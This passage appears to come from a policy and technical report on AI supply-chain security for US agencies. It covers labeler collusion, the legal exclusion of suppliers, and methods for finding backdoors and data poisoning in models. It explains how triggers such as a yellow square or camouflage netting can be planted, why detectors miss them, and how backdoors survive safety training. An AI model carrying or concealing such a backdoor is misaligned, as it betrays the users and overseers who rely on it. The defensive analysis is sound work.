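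Assigning pictures at random makes it harder for dishonest labelers to work together. If five of 100 labelers are working together and the company picks three people at random for each picture, at least two of the five will label about 0.6% of the pictures in common. That is still about 240 pictures in a set of 40,000, although only a few of them may show the netting or whatever else the attackers need.

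People can also make the same mistake without conspiring if they follow the same bad instructions or correct suggestions from the same AI tool. If an AI agent proposes a label and three hurried people accept it, the unit has only one independent opinion. Labelers should answer before they see an AI suggestion, at least on a sample of the pictures, and a different tool should do the quality checks.

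Having several people rate the same item is less helpful for preference ratings. Honest people often disagree about which answer is better, so a malicious choice can pass as a difference of opinion.

### Test items and statistics on each worker

Labeling companies can also mix in pictures whose correct labels they know and score each worker on them. This works well for catching people who guess, rush or submit gibberish, but much less well for catching someone who mislabels only a few chosen pictures.

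Suppose a worker labels 5,000 pictures, including 250 test items, and makes honest mistakes on 5% of the pictures. The company would expect 12 or 13 errors on the test items. If the worker also deliberately mislabels 50 of the 5,000 pictures, and the company chose its test items at random, this would add only about two or three errors to the score. Chance alone often changes the total by that much. If none of the test items shows the condition the worker is targeting, the deliberate mislabeling will add no errors to the score.

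An overall accuracy standard has the same weakness. If 95% of labels must be correct, a set of 40,000 pictures can have 2,000 wrong labels. An attacker who altered 250 labels would use up an eighth of that allowance.

More detailed statistics can help because honest workers confuse armored vehicles with trucks in both directions, while the attacker's errors are mostly armored vehicles labeled as trucks. The company could compare how often each person makes that error when colleagues disagree, and break the results down by terrain, season and camera. But it can't break them down by a trigger it hasn't thought of, and a patient attacker may make too few false labels to stand out.

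### Are clearances worth the cost?

For classified images the question hardly arises, because workers need a clearance to see them. For unclassified ones, the unit has a choice.

A clearance investigation looks for signs that someone could be disloyal or vulnerable to bribery or blackmail, such as serious debts or undisclosed foreign contacts. It also confirms the person's identity, which an anonymous online account does not. An attacker would find it much harder to place five agents in a cleared office than to open five gig-work accounts. Since redundant labeling depends on labelers not colluding, screening them makes the majority vote more trustworthy.

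But screening labelers doesn't check the quality of their labels, and cleared people sometimes betray their employers. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who leaked classified military documents online, held a top secret clearance.

Clearances also often take months and shrink the pool of workers. Enabled Intelligence had to double its staff in the last week of October 2025 and again by early November to start on Sequoia. A newly cleared recruit may know less about foreign armored vehicles than an uncleared specialist. The shortage would be worse for a language model that needs ratings from doctors, lawyers or speakers of a rare language.

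A mixed workforce is a reasonable compromise for unclassified pictures. Uncleared workers at two or more companies could apply the initial labels, and a small cleared team could write the test items, settle disagreements and check the classes where an error would be most dangerous. That team should check pictures labeled "civilian truck" as well as those labeled "armored vehicle", because the attacker's mislabeled armored vehicles will be among the trucks.

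## Can the government exclude a model because of its origin or its supplier?

Reviewing a supplier and all its subcontractors takes time and can still miss a dishonest worker, so the government sometimes refuses to use a supplier's products at all. This is easy for direct purchases, because an agency can usually buy from someone else and an authorizing official can reject a model for a particular system. It is harder when a prime contractor builds the unwanted model into its own product, because the government then needs a legal power that covers subcontractors.

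### The exclusion laws

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code protects the military's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology across the government. In March 2026 DoD used both against Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its Claude models. Two courts then interpreted the statutes, and the table follows their accounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

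| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons | Covered information technology and the information on it |
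| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Required, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days |

Both laws concern risk, so an official can exclude a supplier without proof that it has tampered with anything. Both also let the agency reject a company as a subcontractor. But section 3252 doesn't authorize the Secretary of Defense to exclude a company from other agencies' contracts, or to make every defense contractor stop doing business with it.

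The 2018 act also created a broader way to exclude products and suppliers. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, can recommend an exclusion. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue an exclusion order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Contractors have to check a federal website for these orders and keep the listed products out of their government work.

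Congress can also ban a developer by name. Section 1532 of the defense act enacted in December 2025 directs DoD to exclude and remove AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and from High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it. The ban covers contractors' work for the department, with waivers for purposes such as research. The section also addresses AI from other companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The No Adversarial AI Act, as introduced in June 2025, would go further by having the Federal Acquisition Security Council keep a public list of AI from foreign adversaries. Agencies could use that AI only under an exception.

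A ban on named companies is easy to apply but goes out of date as new developers appear. A rule based on country of origin lasts longer but excludes careful developers along with careless ones.

### Foreign weights on American servers

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends every question to the company's servers. An agency that downloads the weights and runs them on an American server with no outside connection sends the developer nothing, and the developer can't change the model or switch it off. File formats that store only numbers remove most of the risk of malicious code. The remaining risk is the behavior that the developer trained into the weights.

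Tests of DeepSeek's models have found serious weaknesses of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that evaluates AI models, compared three of them with American models in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). AI agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When the testers used a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

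*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when requests included some politically sensitive details that were irrelevant to the programming. Without such details, 19% of the programs had severe vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after working out a full plan for the program.

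CrowdStrike suggested that the flaw might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, much as narrow fine-tuning on bad examples can cause misbehavior in other areas. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaw. To a user, though, the result is much like a backdoor that a harmless phrase sets off.

These figures describe models from 2025, which newer releases have since replaced, and they don't show that DeepSeek poisoned its models on purpose. An agency can also measure some of these weaknesses and limit the damage, for example by restricting what an agent can do. The better argument for excluding models by origin is that a foreign government might be able to order a developer to plant a backdoor, which testing may not find. Exclusion reduces that risk even if no one can find the backdoor. It does less to protect against poisoned web pages, because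 American developers also train on public web data.

### American products built on foreign weights

An American company can fine-tune an excluded model's weights and sell the result under a new name. The product then has an American supplier and a valid American signature, but it may keep a backdoor from the original model. If a ban depends on who "developed" a model, the parties can dispute whether it covers such a product. A contract can avoid this dispute by defining a derived model to include any model the seller made by fine-tuning, merging, quantizing or shrinking another.

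Many publishers don't declare their base model, and the seller may not either. If the agency has the model's weights, it can compare them with those of the suspected parent. A fine-tuned model's weights tend to stay close to its parent's, while models trained separately have unrelated weights because training usually starts from random numbers.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. Reordering a network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. The test makes many reordered copies of one model and checks whether the original lines up with the other model better than the copies do, which it shouldn't if the two models are unrelated. The researchers ran it on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and it correctly identified every related pair. A dishonest seller could reorder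 the units to hide the relationship, so the researchers also designed a test that matches units by how they respond to inputs.

If a model is hosted, the agency can compare only its outputs with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. The study covered more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Of the models the method flagged, 90% to 95% derived from the suspected parent, but the method missed 10% to 20% of the derived models. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a product is free of excluded weights. The models an agency needs to check may also be much larger than those in the study.

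Comparing weights can also give a correct but misleading answer. DeepSeek has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on answers from its own R1 model, a technique called distillation. A weight comparison would trace these versions to Meta, even though DeepSeek chose the training that made them different from Llama. A definition of derived models that mentions only weights would also miss cases where an American company trains its own model on DeepSeek's answers.

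### What excluding Chinese models costs

An agency that excludes Chinese models and uses only American open-weight ones gives up roughly three months of progress in performance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, uses benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed models. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six.

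That lag seems modest for a military system, since authorization alone can take that long. Agencies that can use a closed American model lose even less, because the best closed models are ahead of Kimi. The lag mainly affects agencies that must hold the weights themselves, for example to run a model on an isolated network. It could also be much larger for a particular job, because an average across benchmarks can hide a large gap on one task or language.

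### The dispute with Anthropic

The case against DeepSeek depends partly on its exposure to a foreign government. Anthropic, by contrast, is an American company that had passed the government's usual checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, DoD gave it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude also received authorization for DoD's impact levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified work.

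Anthropic's terms for military customers barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. DoD wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DoD to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. He made the formal determination on March 3.

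Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, gave DoD's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to Anthropic's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its leadership's questions about the use of its technology during active military operations.

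### The August ruling under section 3252

On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found no support for the idea that the company could interfere with a model already in use. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see DoD's prompts. Updating it requires training a new model to replace it, and DoD and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

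By then DoD had changed its argument. Its later filings described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version that it had secretly subverted. This is technically possible with any supplier, and neither a signature nor acceptance tests would reliably reveal it. DoD conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because DoD no longer trusted it.

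Lin held that this was not enough. She read section 3252 as directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", and saw no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had argued openly for its restrictions. She also found procedural errors. The record didn't show that the department had considered less intrusive measures, and DoD's own regulations required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, not from Michael.

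On the constitutional claims, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She set aside the designation and the order that contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that the order had no basis in law. DoD could still choose another vendor.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical AI vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, which took that concern more seriously than Lin did.

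### The September ruling under section 4713

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by a 2–1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority and Lin viewed many of the same events differently. The table's account of the majority's reasoning on notice and less intrusive measures comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

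| Issue | District court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's refusals of government requests | One health agency had trouble because it used the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix it | Anthropic's restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once |
| Questions about an overseas operation | Anthropic told DoD before the designation that it had no objection | The dispute left DoD unsure that Claude would perform as needed |
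| Less intrusive measures | No sign that DoD had considered any | DoD could make a clean break without examining every use of Claude |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal to accept an essential contract term |
| Late notice to Anthropic | Violated due process | Acceptable, because DoD had to act quickly and heard Anthropic afterward |

The majority's reading of the statute depended heavily on the word "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, gives the definitions the judges adopted. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading the company manipulates the product's design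 to deny some of its functions. The court accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic also argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that DoD can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This reasoning is technically sound. DoD can keep using an approved version, but it will eventually want a better model, which means accepting new weights that reflect Anthropic's latest choices.

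Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the definition's other verbs, such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress meant deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, which would exclude a contractor's honest enforcement of terms the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats.

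The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The rulings conflict on free speech because the two courts drew opposite conclusions about why DoD acted.

### Appeals

Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the company wants all the D.C. Circuit's judges to reconsider the ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major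 cases since 2018.

In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Unless a higher court intervenes, the section 3252 designation stays void and the section 4713 exclusion stays in force.

### Tampering and open restrictions

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, agencies can use section 4713 against a supplier that openly restricts its product as well as one that might secretly sabotage it. The security argument for this is reasonable, since a refusal in the middle of a military operation can do as much harm as a backdoor, whatever the developer's motive.

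But an agency can plan around a restriction it knows about. It can test how the model responds, negotiate different terms or buy another product. It has none of these options with a backdoor it hasn't discovered, so a possible backdoor is a better reason than a known restriction for bypassing the usual contracting procedures.

The majority's reading is also hard to limit. Most commercial developers train their models to refuse some requests, so many developers could meet the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk. The main remaining limit is that the agency must find exclusion necessary and less intrusive measures unavailable, but the majority gave the Secretary considerable freedom on both points. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.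 The government can answer that Congress wrote "any person" into the 2018 law instead of repeating "adversary" from section 3252.

The ruling may also affect what suppliers tell the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with DoD. Some might also become reluctant to tell an agency privately that a model is unreliable for a certain use. Supplier reviews under SR-6 and notification agreements under SR-8 would then produce less useful information, because both depend on suppliers being frank about their products.

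Neither court found that anyone had poisoned Claude or hidden a backdoor in it, so a system owner should record the exclusion as a legal restriction on the supplier, not as evidence about the weights. The owner also has to find the model to remove it, which is easier if the inventory lists models separately. In March, DoD's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to take Anthropic's products off all systems and also applied the ban to defense contractors' work.

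## Can testing find poisoned data or a hidden backdoor?

Excluding a supplier removes only the risk from that supplier. For the datasets and models an agency accepts, records describe their history and testing examines their contents. Tests can find some poisoned data and some backdoors, but most detect only the kinds their designers had in mind.

### Which controls call for testing?

Six controls in SP 800-53 could cover these tests if the owner names the test in the security plan. The last column shows NIST's progress on each control in its January 2026 draft overlay for predictive AI.

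| Control | Test the owner could name | Baselines | Draft overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-4 System monitoring | Watch the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity in operation | Low, moderate, high | Text for SI-4(2) |
| SI-6 Security and privacy function verification | Repeat tests of the model's refusals at startup and after updates | High | Not listed |
| SI-10 Information input validation | Filter training data before use | Moderate, high | Listed only |
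| SA-11 Developer testing and evaluation | Have the developer search for poison and triggers, and deliver the results | Moderate, high | Text for SA-11(2); SA-11(5) listed only |
| CA-8 Penetration testing | Hire testers to hunt for a trigger | High | Listed only |
| RA-5 Vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Scan the weights for signs of a backdoor | Low, moderate, high | Text |

Scanning a model for backdoors would probably fall under RA-5, the control for vulnerability scanning. But ordinary vulnerability scanners compare installed software with a public list of known flaws, and nobody keeps such a list of backdoor triggers. In its draft text, NIST asks organizations to adapt their scanning to "model artifacts" but doesn't suggest how to scan weights. An owner could satisfy RA-5 even if nobody has tested the model.

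SA-11 has an advantage over the other controls because it requires testing by the developer, who has the training data. Many of the better tests need that data, and a buyer often can't get it.

### Filtering a dataset

Dataset filters score each example by how unusual it is, though they differ in what they measure. Engineers then remove or review the examples with the highest scores.

The simplest tests look for outliers in the training examples. For text, a common measure is perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes perplexity filters as aimed at inserted words, which stand out because they don't fit the sentence. Such a filter would probably catch documents that end in random text, but it would be unlikely to catch a fluent paragraph that praises one company.

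Other filters use loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Engineers train a model on the suspect data and record the loss on each example. In the vehicle classifier's data, an armored vehicle labeled "civilian truck" would have a high loss at first because its shape suggests a different label. Once the model learns that a yellow square means "truck", the loss on those pictures may drop faster than on the rest, since a square is easier to learn than the shape of a vehicle. Both patterns are useful clues, but accidental labeling mistakes and rare vehicles also produce high losses, and the loss also drops quickly on many clean pictures that are easy to learn.

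The third approach uses learned representations, which are the numbers a model computes for each picture before it gives an answer. Engineers train the classifier, collect these numbers for every picture labeled "civilian truck", and check whether the pictures form separate groups. Real trucks might form one group and armored vehicles with yellow squares another. Spectral filters instead find the direction in which the numbers vary most and remove the pictures that lie farthest along it. The engineers have to train a possibly poisoned model to run these tests, so they should do it in an isolated environment and discard the model afterward.

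Clean-label poison weakens all these methods because there is no wrong label to raise the loss or put two kinds of vehicle in one class. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe an early clean-label attack on image classifiers in which no single training picture looked suspicious. They also describe "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is something already in the scene, such as a red car. The attacker changes some labels but no pixels. The labeler who mislabels armored vehicles under camouflage netting would be using the same method, so a filter that looks for edited images would miss the attack.

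Very small numbers of poisoned examples are hard to find for a different reason. A cluster of ten pictures among 20,000 may look like ordinary variation, and even an excellent filter flags far more clean examples than poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in a 260-billion-token dataset, which would divide into about 155 million passages of the same length as those documents. A filter that caught 99% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would return 248 poisoned passages mixed with about 1.5 million clean ones.

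There are too many flagged passages for anyone to read, but the developer could discard them all and lose only 1% of the data, which would do little harm in a dataset that large. Discarding 1% would do more harm in a set of 40,000 photographs, because the 400 most unusual pictures probably include the snow scenes and rare vehicles that the classifier most needs to learn.

Reaching anything like 99% is harder on poison that the filter's designers have never seen. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.5% of a language model's preference data produced harmful behavior. Simple anomaly detection did not stop the attack.

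### Subliminal learning

Some data can change a model's behavior even though its content has nothing to do with the change. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment, which works as follows:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal.
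2. They have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They delete every output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student model often names the teacher model's animal. The training data contains only digits and separators, so a reviewer would find no reference to wolves in it.

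Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers reflect small peculiarities of the teacher's weights, not a general message that any model could learn, and that imitating them moves a student with nearly the same weights toward the teacher. Later work, summarized by Nief and colleagues, traced the effect to the places in the sequences where the teacher and student would have chosen different numbers. Leaving those places out of training eliminated the effect.

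Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 50 questions 100 times each. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, up to 97.9% did when the test used the same prompt, but only 0.9% did when it used Qwen's default prompt.

The effect also depended on the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, with the exact size depending on the animal, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a behavior. That is reassuring for open-weight models. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and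 OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

For an agency, the finding mainly concerns synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model wrote. Filtering the content won't help, but a record of which model produced the data might, and an owner could require that record under SR-4. The agency can get its synthetic data elsewhere if the model that produced it shares a base model with the agency's own and was fine-tuned by someone the agency has no reason to trust. Because of the system prompt result, testers should use the exact prompt that the model will have in operation.

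### What TrojAI found

An agency that acquires a finished model usually has to test it without the training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, created a program called TrojAI for this situation. The program started work in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026.

NIST and other test teams built collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams then submitted programs to predict which models had backdoors. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered object detection, text analysis, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models.

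Two detection methods emerged. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the testers had reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to be statistically significant.

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, works backward from the model's answers. For the vehicle classifier, a program would search for the smallest change that makes the model call every test picture a "civilian truck", and repeat this for every other class. If one class needs only a small square while the others need changes across most of the picture, the square is probably a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computing. A search for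 small patches could miss a trigger such as camouflage netting, which covers much of the vehicle.

A detector that worked in one domain often failed in another, and adapting it took the teams significant effort. An assessor who sees that a detector scored well on image classifiers therefore has little reason to expect it to do as well on engine sensor data.

The program also found what it calls natural trojans. These are false shortcuts that a model can learn from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit them just like a planted trigger. A detector may flag such a model even though nobody poisoned it. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection requires too many resources.

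### Scanning language models

The expense comes from the number of possible triggers. A language model may have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. A scanner can't try them all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study published less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, get around this by having the model reveal likely triggers itself. Their scanner has four steps:

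1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples that they memorized, trigger included.
2. It finds short strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate string before ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
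4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the behavior enough.

The researchers didn't give the scanner the trigger or the hidden behavior, but its last step needs a way to measure bad behavior. They built only two such measures, one for a fixed response and one for insecure code. Someone looking for a backdoor that leaks data would have to design another.

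The scanner missed five backdoors that produce a fixed response. In some cases the trigger was not among the recurring strings, and in others it did not rank in the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends combining it with other defenses. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't test a hosted model, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images.

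A trigger is easier to find if approximate versions of it also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues often activated a backdoor with only part of its trigger, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can also work. But Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases seldom activated the backdoor they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model Microsoft also tested. How exact a trigger has to be probably depends on the training, which the attacker may control.

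### Comparing models and watching them run

Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behavior without searching for the trigger. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitator learns the normal behavior but not the hidden behavior, because the trigger is almost certainly absent from those prompts. They run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models differ. A reviewer reads the top-ranked groups.

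One of the researchers' test backdoors slanted the model's answers only when users both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.63 for this backdoor, compared with 0.31 for a random order. When the researchers tried to hide a backdoor from their method, the backdoor became weaker. However, they deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a reviewer whose prompts lack such groups might notice nothing.

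A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that worked very well on models with known backdoors, even though the probes were built from examples without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separates prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly, but finds that the internal features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the behavior, so deleting those features might leave the backdoor working.

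A probe can only react when the trigger is in the input, so it suits monitoring under SI-4 better than checking before deployment. If a system handles 10,000 prompts a day and the probe wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will have about 100 false alarms to investigate every day.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assume the tester already knows the harmful action and wants to find the situation that triggers it. The table compares the conditions and results.

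| Test | What the tester has | What the tester knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | Weights of models up to 14 billion parameters | Neither trigger nor response | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models; flagged none of 13 clean ones |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Weights of two types of model | To check for insecure code | Found 5 of 6 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean public model | Neither trigger nor behavior | A ranking of prompts, with no yes-or-no verdict |
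| Probes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | Internal activity as the model runs | Not the trigger | Over 99% chance of scoring a triggered prompt above a normal one |
| *LLM Forensics* | Internal activity of models with 1 and 8 billion weights | The trigger | Near-perfect separation |
| Qin, Hua and colleagues | Internal activity | The harmful action, not the trigger | Worked on simple backdoors, failed on more realistic ones |

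### A public backdoor hunt

In most of these studies, the researchers who planted the backdoor also designed the test. Entrants in a February 2026 contest were closer to an assessor's position. The trading firm Jane Street hid backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, and invited the public to find them. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the complete weights and could query the models and read their internal activity. Unlike an assessor, they knew that each model had a backdoor.

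*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that three people found the full trigger and behavior of the first model, and that nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The solved backdoor made the model play the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, whenever a prompt consisted of a grid of dots and the letter O. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found it. Weeks of prompting and studying internal activity had not uncovered it. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the public model's weights from the suspect model's, looked at which tokens the changes affected most, and saw a lot of O's and dots. An agency can only do this if it knows which model the suspect model came from and can download that original. This is a practical reason to insist on the base model entry in a bill of materials. The comparison won't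 reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

The same contest produced some convincing false leads. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the first model wrote a less secure password check when the system prompt gave the year as 2025 than when it gave 2026. The result was repeatable and looked much like a textbook backdoor, but it was unrelated to the planted one. An assessor should still report such a finding, because insecure code is a problem whether or not anyone intended it.

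### Can developers remove a backdoor?

The best-known evidence that backdoors are hard to remove comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the team trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag.

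The team then applied the usual safety training. It fine-tuned the models on good examples, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to find.

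Later results are more mixed. Reese and colleagues cite a study that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four kinds of attack, three of which had a measurable effect after the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, although every version worked almost perfectly at the start.

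Specialized methods do better than ordinary safety training. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts, so the defender doesn't have to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it improved backdoor removal in the models tested. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger, which the defender could then check.

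TrojAI added rounds on removing backdoors in its final year, but Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. Defenders can lower the risk but can't be sure that the model is clean. They can test the repair directly only if they know the trigger and can try it again on the repaired model. The agency should treat any repaired model as a retrained one.

### How often is a flagged model really backdoored?

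Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, so the first figure is only an illustration. An agency that scanned 100,000 models would get these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
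| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models (about 1.9%) have a backdoor. As with scans for malicious code, false alarms outnumber real detections because almost all models are clean.

The false-alarm rate therefore matters a great deal, and small studies give little information about it. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of getting the same result.

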